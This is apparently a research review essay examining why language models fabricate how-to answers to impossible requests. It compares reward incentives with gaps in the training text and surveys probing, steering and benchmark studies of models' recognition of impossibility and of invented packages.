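The survey covers tests, not the rewards developers use in post-training. Developers presumably favor training methods that raise test scores, so the tests probably influence the models. But the survey doesn't measure how strong that influence is, and developers also train models specifically to avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite work in which training on human feedback reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

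The argument is also hard to apply to impossible requests. The proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention would earn the point. No steps can earn it when the goal is unreachable, so false steps and an honest refusal both score zero.

The pressure to answer has to come from the reachable goals instead. Suppose a test has 100 how-to tasks, 90 of them reachable, and awards a point only for steps that work. A model whose steps work for 45 of the reachable goals scores 45 if it attempts everything. If it recognizes the ten unreachable goals and says so, it still scores 45. If it also declines five reachable goals where it had a 20% chance of success, it scores 44 on average. Because recognizing an unreachable goal earns nothing and declining a reachable one can lose points, a model that finds the two hard to tell apart does best by attempting them all.

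Awarding a point for each correct impossibility statement would raise the careful model's score to 54, but some pressure to give steps would remain. If a model's steps work for half of the reachable goals, giving steps still has the higher expected score unless the chance that a goal is unreachable exceeds one in three.

### Training on how-to procedures

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to check this argument against an actual reward for how-to answers. Chang, Lo and colleagues started with 980,000 web pages that Wettig and colleagues' classifier had labeled as tutorials. GPT-4.1 extracted goals and steps from these pages, and filtering left 351,162 procedures on 14 topics, ranging from making glazed nuts to selling a share in an apartment. They set aside 7,000 as a test and used others for training. Every goal comes with a reference procedure taken from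 a web page.

One filter removed procedures whose steps could not plausibly reach their goal. It screened out bad instructions rather than impossible goals as such, but Chang and colleagues did not keep the rejected procedures as examples of what can't be done. Other filters dropped tasks that depended on a named product, involved on-screen menus or consisted purely of mathematics. These exclusions were sensible, since menus change and nobody can check them without the software, but they would rule out both the Soundslice importer and cot(−540°). Chang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 delete any step about something to avoid or rewrite it as a positive action, so few warnings in the original steps can have survived.

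During training and testing, the model receives a goal, a list of resources and the exact number of steps required, and is told to return only the steps. A judge compares the model's steps with the reference and looks for a critical failure, such as a missing action or a contradiction that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. The judge is a small model that Chang and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 examples.

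A model can't earn the judge's point by declining to answer. GPT-5 declined one test item, apparently for safety reasons. The item asked for a laboratory protocol for copying a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and the judge recorded a critical failure because the reply gave no usable steps.

A plain refusal scores even worse under the full training reward, which gives up to one point each for the judge's verdict, a correctly numbered list with the right number of steps, and a length close to the reference. With the right format and length, working steps earn 3 points and failing steps earn 2. By the published formula, a one-sentence refusal of 20 tokens would earn about 0.02 points against a reference of average length (97 tokens). By contrast, the tests in Kalai and colleagues' survey mostly score a refusal and a failed answer equally.

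In this setting the penalty is fair, because each goal has a known procedure and a refusal would be an over-refusal. As Chang and colleagues intended, reinforcement learning raised the share of test answers without a critical failure, from 30.3% to 43.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 38.5% to 48.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one, and from 27.3% to 37.9% for Olmo 3 7B Think. The gains were smaller, mostly 7 to 9 points, when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers. Average scores on 12 other benchmarks barely changed.

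An earlier run shows how closely models follow whatever is rewarded. Without the points for length, the larger Qwen3 model wrote answers 53% longer than the references and reached 67.0%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for longer answers.

These results don't show whether this training makes false how-to answers more common. None of the 12 other benchmarks tests whether a model declines impossible requests, and the how-to test contains only goals with a reference procedure. The reward gives a clear incentive to produce steps every time, but the habit may not carry over to goals that have no procedure. Asking the models about invented product features before and after the training would be a fairly easy way to find out.

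### What this view concedes to missing text

Kalai and Vempala made part of the missing-text argument themselves, in a footnote. They consider a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. A model could stop and admit that it has no idea, but they note that this is unlikely if its training data lacks such retractions.

The 2025 mathematics has a similar implication. To show that their bound is nearly tight, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that has memorized every answer in its corpus. For an unfamiliar question, it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that response occurs for the question in the training distribution. If people declined to answer 3% of such questions in writing, this model would decline 3% of them too. Kalai and colleagues also list questions that differ substantially from the training text as a source of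 error, and a question about a feature nobody has mentioned could well be one.

*How2Everything* suggests another way that missing text and rewards overlap. Its training tasks come from pages that describe how to do something, so its reward, like the text, leaves out things that can't be done. If other developers also build how-to tasks from web pages, missing text could cause false how-to answers through the choice of tasks, even if pretraining did no harm. A developer could fix that without changing the corpus by writing some impossible tasks and rewarding the model for saying they can't be done.

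The two explanations still imply different remedies. If rewards are the main cause, adding statements about impossibility to the corpus would do little good, because training that rewards only attempts to answer would remove the refusals those statements produced. Developers would have to change the scoring instead.

But new scoring may not be enough. In a study of achievable goals, Chang and colleagues applied the same post-training to versions of Olmo 3 7B from different points in pretraining. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the version from 10% of the way through and 20.3 points to the one from the end. Rewards seem to work much better when pretraining has already supplied the ability. If impossibility statements are rare enough in the corpus, rewarding a model for making them may have little effect.

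### Replies and later versions

The idea that grading encourages bluffing was familiar before 2025, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* pointed out that September. The article still allowed that OpenAI may have found the answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the precedent and mention school exams that deduct points for wrong answers. In *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, Abbott wrote "I don't buy it" of the company's summary.

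Kalai and colleagues claim less than the slogan that tests cause hallucinations. In OpenAI's summary, they write that wrong incentives are "partly" why hallucinations persist, and that evaluations "do not directly cause" them. In a talk about the paper, co-author Santosh Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical".

The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), keeps both claims, puts the one about grading in its title, and adds experiments. According to the notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the core experiments ask four leading models the 4,326 factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, with different instructions about abstaining. These experiments can show whether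 models adjust when told to be careful, but not that scoring during training made them careless, because the models' training stays the same throughout. They also don't involve procedures or impossible goals.

### What base models could reveal

If rewards for answering were the only cause of false steps, base models should rarely produce them, because they have had no post-training. But Kalai and colleagues expect base models to make many errors and post-training to remove some of them. Bad answers from a base model would therefore be evidence against the claim that rewards are the only cause, but not against Kalai and colleagues' explanation.

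Chang and colleagues tested five Olmo models at several stages. The table gives the share of how-to answers in which the judge found no critical failure. The final base model is the version produced by a second, shorter stage of pretraining.

| Model | End of main pretraining | Final base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 1.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 10.4% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
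| Olmo 2 32B | 17.7% | 35.5% | 40.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.6% | 24.9% | 30.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 31.0% | 38.3% | 43.2% |

Instructions that don't work are already very common in base models. Post-training made them a little rarer in four of the five models and slightly more common in the smallest. This is some evidence against the idea that post-training creates the problem from nothing.

However, it is weak evidence about false how-to answers. All of the goals were reachable, so the failures were mostly ordinary mistakes, such as leaving out a cooking time. The prompt also made it hard for the base models to abstain. It contained three examples of goals followed by steps, then a new goal and the words "Exactly 5 steps to achieve the goal" (or another number). A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so it would probably have written steps for an impossible goal too, whatever it had learned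 about impossibility from its corpus.

A fairer test would use neutral wording and a mixture of reachable and unreachable goals. A researcher could compare the probabilities that the base and post-trained versions of a model give to "You can't" and to a typical first step, instead of grading whole replies. If the base model gave "You can't" a clearly higher probability for the unreachable goals than for the reachable ones, and the post-trained model gave it almost none for either kind, that would point to post-training. If the base model already gave it almost none for either kind, the corpus would be the more likely cause.

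## The case that models recognise impossibility but fail to act on it

In August 2026, Du and Hu argued from a study of mathematics and code that, before answering, models often have the information they need to say "You can't" but fail to use it.

### Finding a direction for impossibility

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers for every token. One can picture this list, called the hidden state, as a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions. Suppose there were only two numbers, and the average hidden state was (4, 1) for possible requests and (4, 3) for impossible ones. The direction from the first average to the second is (0, 1). A researcher could guess whether a new request was possible by measuring how far its hidden state lies along that direction, which here means reading only the second number.

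To find such a direction in real models, Du and Hu needed prompts that differed mainly in whether they had an answer. They had a language model generate 800 matched pairs about mathematics and 800 about the programming language Python, then checked the pairs with scripts. An impossible prompt might ask for the square root of −9 in the real numbers, or for the result of adding 5 to the text "hello", which causes an error. The possible and impossible prompts were about equally long, so they couldn't be distinguished by length alone.

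Du and Hu recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, before the model had generated any of its reply. Using half of the prompts, they identified the 100 directions along which the answerable ones varied most, which mainly reflect topic and wording, and removed those components from every hidden state. They then averaged what was left for each group and took the difference:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / |m₁ − m₀|

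Here m₁ is the average for impossible prompts and m₀ is the average for possible ones. Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. They scored each of the remaining prompts by how closely its hidden state pointed along d.

The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen impossible prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen possible one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the mean AUC was 0.939, and the lowest for any model on either subject was 0.841. The direction was much worse at separating hard answerable questions from easy ones (AUC 0.61), so it doesn't simply measure difficulty.

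The AUC varies widely between kinds of problem. In an earlier set of eight models, it was at least 0.97 for division by zero, but between 0.67 and 0.87 for trigonometric functions with no value. That group includes cot(−540°), the example Du and Hu use to introduce the problem. A zero after a division sign is visible in the prompt, whereas a model has to work out that −540° is a multiple of 180°. Part of the high average AUC may therefore come from detecting expressions that look suspicious.

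### Comparing recognition with refusal

Du and Hu suspected that models that recognize impossibility still answer because the signal doesn't reach the mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. Earlier research had traced that mechanism largely to a single direction. Du and Hu extracted this direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, then measured the cosine of the angle between it and the impossibility direction. The mean was 0.087, on a scale where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. They conclude that the failure lies in "routing", meaning that the signal exists but refusal doesn't depend on it.

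This comparison is weaker evidence for a routing failure than it may seem. Danger and impossibility are different ideas, so one would expect their directions to be nearly at right angles. A later layer could still read one direction and act on the other. The result also depends somewhat on the method. Without removing the components for topic and wording, the mean cosine was 0.240, and it reached 0.781 for one model on code. (Du and Hu attribute about four-fifths of the larger figure to those shared components.)

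The right reply to cot(−540°) is "undefined", and a model can give it without the mechanism it uses to refuse to help with a crime. Du and Hu classified four models' replies to impossible prompts. The model pointed out the problem in 184 of 386 cases, and none of the replies was an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer". So these models evidently have some other way of turning recognition into a suitable reply, which works about half the time.

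Du and Hu also compared the impossible prompts where a model pointed out the problem with those it answered anyway. The impossibility signal was stronger, on average, when the model pointed out the problem. The direction from the average of the answered prompts to the average of the others had a positive cosine with the impossibility direction in all eight combinations of model and subject (mean 0.38). The difference was clear in five of the eight and uncertain in the other three. Some false answers may therefore happen because the signal is weak, rather than because the model fails to act on a strong one.

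### Steering the model

A direction can be readable without having any effect on what a model does, so Du and Hu also tried steering. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model generates its reply:

h′ = h + αd

In the two-number example, steering with α = 2 would move a typical possible request from (4, 1) to (4, 3), where impossible requests usually lie. If the direction affects the model's answers, the model should start calling a valid problem invalid.

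Du and Hu added the direction on possible prompts that the model had answered normally, and subtracted it on impossible prompts where the model had pointed out the problem. They compared how often this changed the reply with how often steering by the same amount along a random direction did. They ran 24 tests, covering four models, three datasets and both operations. In ten of them, the best steering strength changed replies 33 to 52 percentage points more often than the random direction did.

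The effect was clearest in Mistral-7B, a small open model. As the steering dose increased, the share of answerable code prompts that it began to treat as invalid, after subtracting the random direction's effect, rose from 2.1% to 12.5% and then 35.4%. Only Mistral-7B exceeded 30 points for both operations in both mathematics and code. Qwen3-14B did so for both operations in code but for neither in mathematics. Stronger steering often made models produce repetitive or meaningless text, which Du and Hu didn't count as a change of reply.

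These tests show that the direction can influence replies, but neither covers the most important case, in which a model gives a false answer to an impossible request and a stronger signal might prevent it. Du and Hu's broader test of 16 models comes closer. At the best dose, steering reduced the rate of false answers to impossible prompts by an average of 13 percentage points in mathematics and 9 in code. Du and Hu scored these replies by matching patterns in the text and treat the results only as supporting evidence. Still, if a strong signal were present and only needed amplifying, I would expect larger reductions.

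The scoring of the main steering tests also has weaknesses. Language models helped to label the replies, and Du reviewed only the uncertain cases. A second check of 37 apparent successes for Mistral-7B on code rejected 10, usually because the model had given a normal answer and then added an irrelevant warning. Replacing an earlier keyword-based method with the stricter labels reduced 17 of the 24 effects.

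### Reasoning models that notice and carry on

With reasoning models, researchers can look for signs of recognition in both the written reasoning and the hidden state. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, from August 2025, tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. The researchers told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked enough information.

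Even with that instruction, correct abstention ranged from 16.9% to 54.2%. When a model failed, it either invented the missing detail and gave an answer, or kept revisiting the problem until it reached a 10,000-token limit, often after remarking that information seemed to be missing.

The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at points such as the word "wait" and made the models answer immediately. The models could then answer "I don't know" in more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, and in a notable share of those that had ended in an invented answer. When asked, they could also often explain what was wrong with the problem. This second test is less convincing, because the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable, which makes the flaw easier to find.

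They also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden state, to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. Its accuracy rose during the reasoning and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. This measurement includes the model's own reasoning, unlike Du and Hu's. By the end, a model may already have written that a value is missing, so the probe might partly be detecting that statement.

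Then, whenever the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the researchers inserted an instruction that warned the model that information might be missing and told it to stop if its reasoning depended on an unstated value. They also let the model finish early. The table shows the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

| Model | Correct abstention | Invented answer | Ran out of tokens | Accuracy on answerable problems |
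|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 27.8% → 15.7% | 55.3% → 23.4% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 25.0% → 14.8% | 53.9% → 11.3% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 25.0% → 15.9% | 38.0% → 9.9% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 16.6% → 12.4% | 36.3% → 12.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 17.9% → 9.5% | 27.8% → 12.3% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

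Abstention rose a great deal with little loss of accuracy, but most of the increase came from attempts that would otherwise have run out of tokens. Invented answers, which are closer to false how-to answers, fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. The wording of the added instruction accounts for much of that drop, because letting models finish early without it made invented answers more common in all five models.

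None of the comparisons inserted the same instruction at random points or on every problem, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depended on the model's internal signal and how much on the instruction itself. The probe did outperform a simpler method that interrupted the model and checked whether it would say "I don't know". For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, correct abstention was 73.9% with the probe and 41.6% with the simpler method.

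### When a familiar name turns off the default

The studies so far concern problems that break a rule or lack a necessary value. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a mechanism that may be more relevant to nonexistent things. Its researchers traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku (patterns of internal activity associated with particular concepts) affect one another and the model's reply.

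The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about that name and declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features was active, and the researchers found that these features are on by default whenever a user makes a request. When they asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for a familiar person and a known answer suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". When they artificially activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport.

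*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had already found directions that indicate whether a model recognises the subject of a question. Steering along them could make the model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. Similarly, the name of a well-known product could suppress the default refusal when a user asks about a feature that doesn't exist.

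In such a case the model would be mistaking familiarity with the product for knowledge of the feature, rather than ignoring its recognition that something was impossible. Anthropic's evidence is also limited to a few prompts and one model, and the researchers had to intervene strongly to change the model's replies. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

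### A readable signal may not be knowledge the model uses

A probe can detect a pattern that plays no part in the model's reply. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained two probes on seven models working on mathematics problems. One predicted whether a problem was solvable, and the other predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to count the license plates whose two letters had to be both different and the same. The first probe indicated that the problem was unsolvable, while the second correctly predicted that the model would answer anyway.

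When the prompt allowed models to answer that a problem was unsolvable, only the second probe's verdict changed in 19% to 35% of cases, and only the first probe's changed in 7% to 18%. Xiros and colleagues infer that prompts mainly change models' answers rather than their knowledge. But they trained the first probe on hidden states from several versions of the prompt, with the same correct label for a problem in every version. That training would push the probe to ignore changes in the prompt, so some of its stability comes from how it was trained.

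The steering results are more informative. In two Qwen models, steering increased abstention on unsolvable problems, but it had to be limited to moments when the first probe indicated that something was wrong. Without that limit, strong steering made the smaller model abstain on most solvable problems. In Gemma and Llama models, steering changed the internal signals as intended but had no detectable effect on abstention. A signal that researchers can read and alter without changing the reply is poor evidence that the model recognises impossibility but fails to say so.

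Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar gap with truthfulness and sentiment. The direction that best detected each property was not the one that best changed the model's behavior. When they steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions, abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where the model's wrong answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it stayed the same. If this carries over to impossible requests, steering would be least effective against the false how-to answers that a model gives most consistently.

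The signal also seems to depend on the kind of problem. When Du and Hu repeated their steering tests with questions about a passage, adding the direction on answerable questions changed replies only 4 to 24 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. They couldn't reliably measure the effect of subtracting the direction on unanswerable questions, because the models' replies almost never stated that the passage lacked the answer. In a separate check on eight models, a direction learned from mathematics separated questions with false premises from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.90. False-premise questions are the closest of these problems to how-to requests about nonexistent features, and for some models the direction did little better than guessing. In *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, steering helped when an image and a question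 were incompatible, but did less when the only problem was that a list lacked the correct option.

### Whether recognition rules out missing text

Du and Hu found that possible and impossible requests in mathematics and code look different inside the model. If missing text were the whole cause of false how-to answers, the two should look alike, so the results refute that strong version of the missing-text explanation for many structural impossibilities. They don't refute it for nonexistence, because none of their prompts was about a product feature that people have never mentioned.

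The signal may also come from text. Du and Hu found it in six base models, with a mean AUC of 0.977 on the mathematics prompts, so the models acquired it during pretraining, presumably from textbooks, worked examples and error messages. In the same six pairs of base and tuned models, post-training changed the signal's cosine with the refusal direction by between −0.008 and +0.110, so it neither created nor removed the separation between recognition and harmful-request refusal.

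A corpus could teach a model to recognize impossibility without teaching it how to respond to impossible requests. People who know that something is impossible seldom ask how to do it, and people who don't know may never write the question down. The corpus would then contain few impossible requests followed by any reply. Pretraining would do little to teach the model to link its internal signal of impossibility to "You can't", and the model might instead follow the general pattern of answering how-to questions with steps.

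An experiment with invented products could distinguish a lack of text about impossibility from a failure to use what the text taught. A researcher could write manuals for 400 fictional music programs, each stating which file types the program can and cannot import, and continue pretraining two copies of a small base model on them. Both copies would also train on the same number of forum threads about 200 of the programs. In one copy's threads, people would ask only about imports that work and receive steps, while in the other's, some would ask about imports that don't work and be told so. Both copies would then go through identical post-training with no impossible requests.

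The test would use the other 200 programs, which have manuals but no threads. The researcher would ask each copy how to import various files, record its replies and check its hidden state for a signal that separates possible from impossible requests. If the signal was equally strong in both copies, but the copy trained on threads about failed imports said "You can't" much more often, missing text would explain why the other copy recognised impossibility but often didn't say so. If both copies had the signal and gave false steps equally often, more text of this kind wouldn't be enough, and the case for a separate failure to act on recognition would be much stronger. If only the copy with the additional threads had the signal, the missing text would have prevented recognition.

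## Do models do better where the impossibility is written down?

If missing text causes false how-to answers, models should give far fewer of them about tasks that many texts say are impossible than about impossible tasks that no text says are impossible. Dasu and colleagues tested this prediction fairly directly by giving 17 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) requests of both kinds.

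### The requests and the judge

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 programming requests by hand, each with a note explaining what is wrong with it. Of these, 118 ask for something theoretically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Most of the others name a plausible package, compiler flag or language feature that doesn't exist. A smaller group contains misspelled package names, libraries from the wrong programming language and classic problems with a twist. Some requests in this group have a good answer, such as using the correctly spelled package. There were also 91 controls, which change a request just enough to make it possible to fulfill.

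Their taxonomy starts with the kind of truth an answer violates. An "absolute" hallucination contradicts something that holds everywhere and always, such as the fact that no lossless compression program can shrink every file. A "relative" one is false now but could become true, such as a reference to a package that nobody has published yet. This is close to the line between structural impossibility and nonexistence. (They class a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, as relative, presumably because nobody has proved that there isn't one.)

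The taxonomy also covers when a programmer would notice the problem. Of the hallucinations, 47% would fail when someone tried to install, import or call the invented thing. Another 43% would run without errors, but a comment or explanation makes a false claim about what the code does. The last part of the taxonomy covers the model's behavior. In 66% of hallucinations the model gave the code with no warning, and in 19% it wrote the code after warning that something might be wrong. In most of the rest, it solved a different problem without mentioning the change.

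Claude Opus 4.6 could see the explanatory note when it judged the replies. One of the researchers also labeled 138 of the replies, and Claude agreed with those labels on the outcome 94% of the time and on the behavior 67% of the time, so the behavior figures are rough. The 94% may be slightly too high, because the researcher re-examined every disagreement before finalizing the labels.

### Theorems and package names

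Of the replies, 54% were fabrications, 31% were refusals, and 15% were sound answers, such as code using the package the user had meant to name. Models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 control requests, so the refusals don't reflect a general reluctance to answer. The table shows how often models of different sizes fabricated an answer, with size measured in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

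| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | JavaScript and Rust packages only | Typos and other twists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% | 10% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% | 13% |

The large models fit the missing-text prediction well. They fabricated answers about twice as often for nonexistent things as for theoretical impossibilities. Within the theoretical group, models also did best on what Dasu and colleagues call the well-known cases, which are impossible speed or memory claims, limits of machine learning, and security myths. Across all 17 models, the fabrication rate was 42% for these cases, compared with about 52% for the whole theoretical group.

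The small models' results are harder to explain this way. Their training text presumably included plenty of computer science, yet they did almost as badly on theorems as on invented packages. Having the impossibility written down seems to help only a model capable enough to learn from it.

Two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family allow a cleaner comparison of sizes because they share a training recipe. The fabrication rate on theoretical impossibilities was 30% for the 20-billion-parameter model and 26% for the 120-billion-parameter model. On nonexistent things, the rates were 79% and 80%. This pattern fits the missing-text view, but the improvement on theoretical impossibilities is small.

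The request for dotenv-vault-lite shows a typical failure. A user on a deadline wants to use this JavaScript package to load environment variables, which are settings such as passwords that a program reads when it starts. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study with 671 billion parameters, replied with an install command, an example that looked as if it would work, a set of options, a TypeScript version and a sensible tip about keeping the settings file out of shared code. Sixteen of the 17 models fabricated an answer to this request.

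DeepSeek's answer gives options that dotenv, a real and very popular package, accepts. The model seems to have attached documentation it had learned for dotenv to the invented name. We would expect this from a model trained on a great deal of text about a similar package and none about the requested one, but also from a model trained to always be helpful.

Models caught a misspelling of a real package 86% of the time, but they fabricated an answer 94% of the time when a request named a fictional JavaScript package. They can correct a misspelling of "requests", a common Python package, because so many pages mention the real name. Hardly anyone writes that the misspelled version doesn't exist, so the 86% shouldn't be counted as a success for impossibility statements.

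### When an unfamiliar name is informative

The rates also differ between programming languages. Models fabricated answers for 94% of nonexistent JavaScript packages, 63% of Python ones and 33% of Java ones. Nobody has denied that any of these packages exist, so a lack of denials can't explain the differences.

What a model can infer from missing text might explain the differences between subcategories. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports about 4.2 million registered names for npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 857,000 for PyPI, the Python one. Nobody could be familiar with most of npm, so not recognizing a name there is weak evidence that the package doesn't exist. This explanation is tentative because each subcategory in Dasu and colleagues' benchmark has only 6 to 20 requests, and some of the invented names may be more convincing than others.

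Invented algorithms are also hard for the missing-text view to explain. Dasu and colleagues put them in the theoretical group, but a request to implement "Zeta-Gradient BFS" is really a case of nonexistence, because the goal (searching a graph) is achievable and only the named method is made up. No textbook contains a statement that this algorithm doesn't exist, yet Dasu and colleagues report that large models did much better than small ones in every theoretical subcategory, including this one. Perhaps there are few enough well-known graph algorithms that a large model can recognize an unfamiliar name as probably made up.

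### Other explanations for the gap

A model can sometimes work out a theoretical impossibility without having read about it. One request is for code in which every thread takes two locks in the same order, while one thread takes A then B and another takes B then A. The contradiction is in the request itself. Another request is for guaranteed agreement between computers on a network with no time limits, even if one of them crashes. Researchers proved decades ago that no deterministic method can guarantee this, but a model that hadn't read about the proof would struggle to rediscover it. The figures for theoretical impossibilities combine both kinds of request, so they can't show how much of the large models' advantage comes from better recall and how much from better reasoning.

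We also can't be sure that size explains the improvement. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so the largest models also benefited from newer training methods. Dasu and colleagues ran every model of up to 32 billion parameters compressed to four bits per value, and the larger ones at full precision. Either difference could explain some of the improvement, although it isn't obvious why either would help more with theorems than with package names.

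The most serious difficulty is that establishing that something doesn't exist may require a lookup. The name dotenv-vault-lite doesn't show whether anyone has published a package called that, and even a correct denial can go out of date. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 package names that models had invented became real packages within about six months. If a model can't access the registry, the best reply is probably that it doesn't know the package and the user should check.

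Systems that can look things up seem to handle questions about nonexistent things well. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant with web search and a local library of papers. Its developers tested it on 100 papers they had made up, most of them identified only by a fake DOI (the code that identifies a published paper). The system correctly declined 98% and 100% of the time with two of its three underlying language models, and at least 72% of the time with the third, gpt-oss-20b. There was no matching test with the search turned off, and the surrounding software also contributed to the results, so these numbers don't measure how much the lookup itself helped.

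A lookup wouldn't catch everything, either. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent things, the models in Dasu and colleagues' study wrote ordinary code using real packages and merely described it as using the fictional one, which a registry check wouldn't detect. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested tools that inspect Python code without running it, some of which compare it with the real contents of libraries. Depending on the model and the test, the tools caught between 14% and 85% of the hallucinations about libraries. After reviewing cases by hand, the team estimated that no such tool could catch more than 48.5% to 77%.

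### How much the wording matters

Each request in Dasu and colleagues' benchmark came in one of ten wordings. Models fabricated an answer 64% of the time when the request sounded like routine work, such as an example for a company's internal documentation, compared with 43% when it sounded like a question from someone learning the language. Rates for wordings that mentioned a deadline or a demanding boss fell in between, so pressure doesn't seem to be the cause. Dasu and colleagues suggest that the rate depends on whether the request sounds already approved.

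Each request had only one wording, so differences between the requests may explain part of this 21-point gap. But a program chose the wordings more or less at random, and the order stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the subcategory. For the same reason, wording is unlikely to explain the gap between theorems and packages. But with only one wording per request, 54% can't be taken as the rate at which models fail in ordinary use.

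*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested wording more directly. Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those with no match in Dolma, an openly available corpus of more than 2 trillion tokens. Then they either asked models whether the thing exists or asked a question that assumes it does, such as what it means.

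Across six mid-sized open models, 16.2% of replies to the direct question treated the invention as real, compared with 33.4% of replies to the question about meaning. This supports the idea that models answer a how-to question as if what it presupposes were true.

Presupposition can't be the full explanation, because asking when or where something originated also assumes that it exists, and some models did better on those questions than when asked directly whether it existed. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 14.3% of invented terms when asked if they existed but supplied a date for only 0.9%. Scoring may be part of the reason, since a reply that no date is on record counts as abstention even if it implies that the term is real. A model also has more freedom to improvise when asked for a meaning than when asked for a year.

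Jung and Gonen's results raise a bigger problem for missing text as the only cause. No page in Dolma mentions any of these inventions, and the developers' own corpora probably contain few if any of them. Yet the overall fabrication rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Even two generations of Google's Gemma models differed enormously. When asked what an invented term meant, Gemma 2 9B made something up 27.6% of the time and Gemma 3 12B did so 87.3% of the time. The corpus was presumably just as silent for both, so something else in how Google built them must have made the difference, and post-training is an obvious candidate. (Some of the models with low rates, including Llama 3.1 8B, also abstained more often about real things.)

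### Closed models

Dasu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and there is less evidence on closed ones. Jung and Gonen included two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked whether invented terms existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for 2.8% of them, but it supplied meanings for 35.0%. For invented events, places and creative works, the two rates were almost the same, at 29.3% and 28.6%.

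Churilov tested models from more companies, giving five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026. This repeated a test that Spracklen and colleagues ran on models from 2023 and 2024. Four of the five models were closed: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned didn't exist. In the earlier test, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

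These rates are far below 94%, but the two studies measure different things. Churilov asked ordinary questions with real solutions, and the models came up with the false names themselves. Dasu and colleagues supplied the false name and recorded whether the model went along with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 appears in both studies, with very different results. In Churilov's test, 4.8% of the packages it mentioned were invented, in line with the closed models, though DeepSeek's service may have switched to another version during the test. In Dasu and colleagues' test, it fabricated an answer for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. A closed model's low rate on ordinary questions therefore gives little assurance that it would question a false name from the user.

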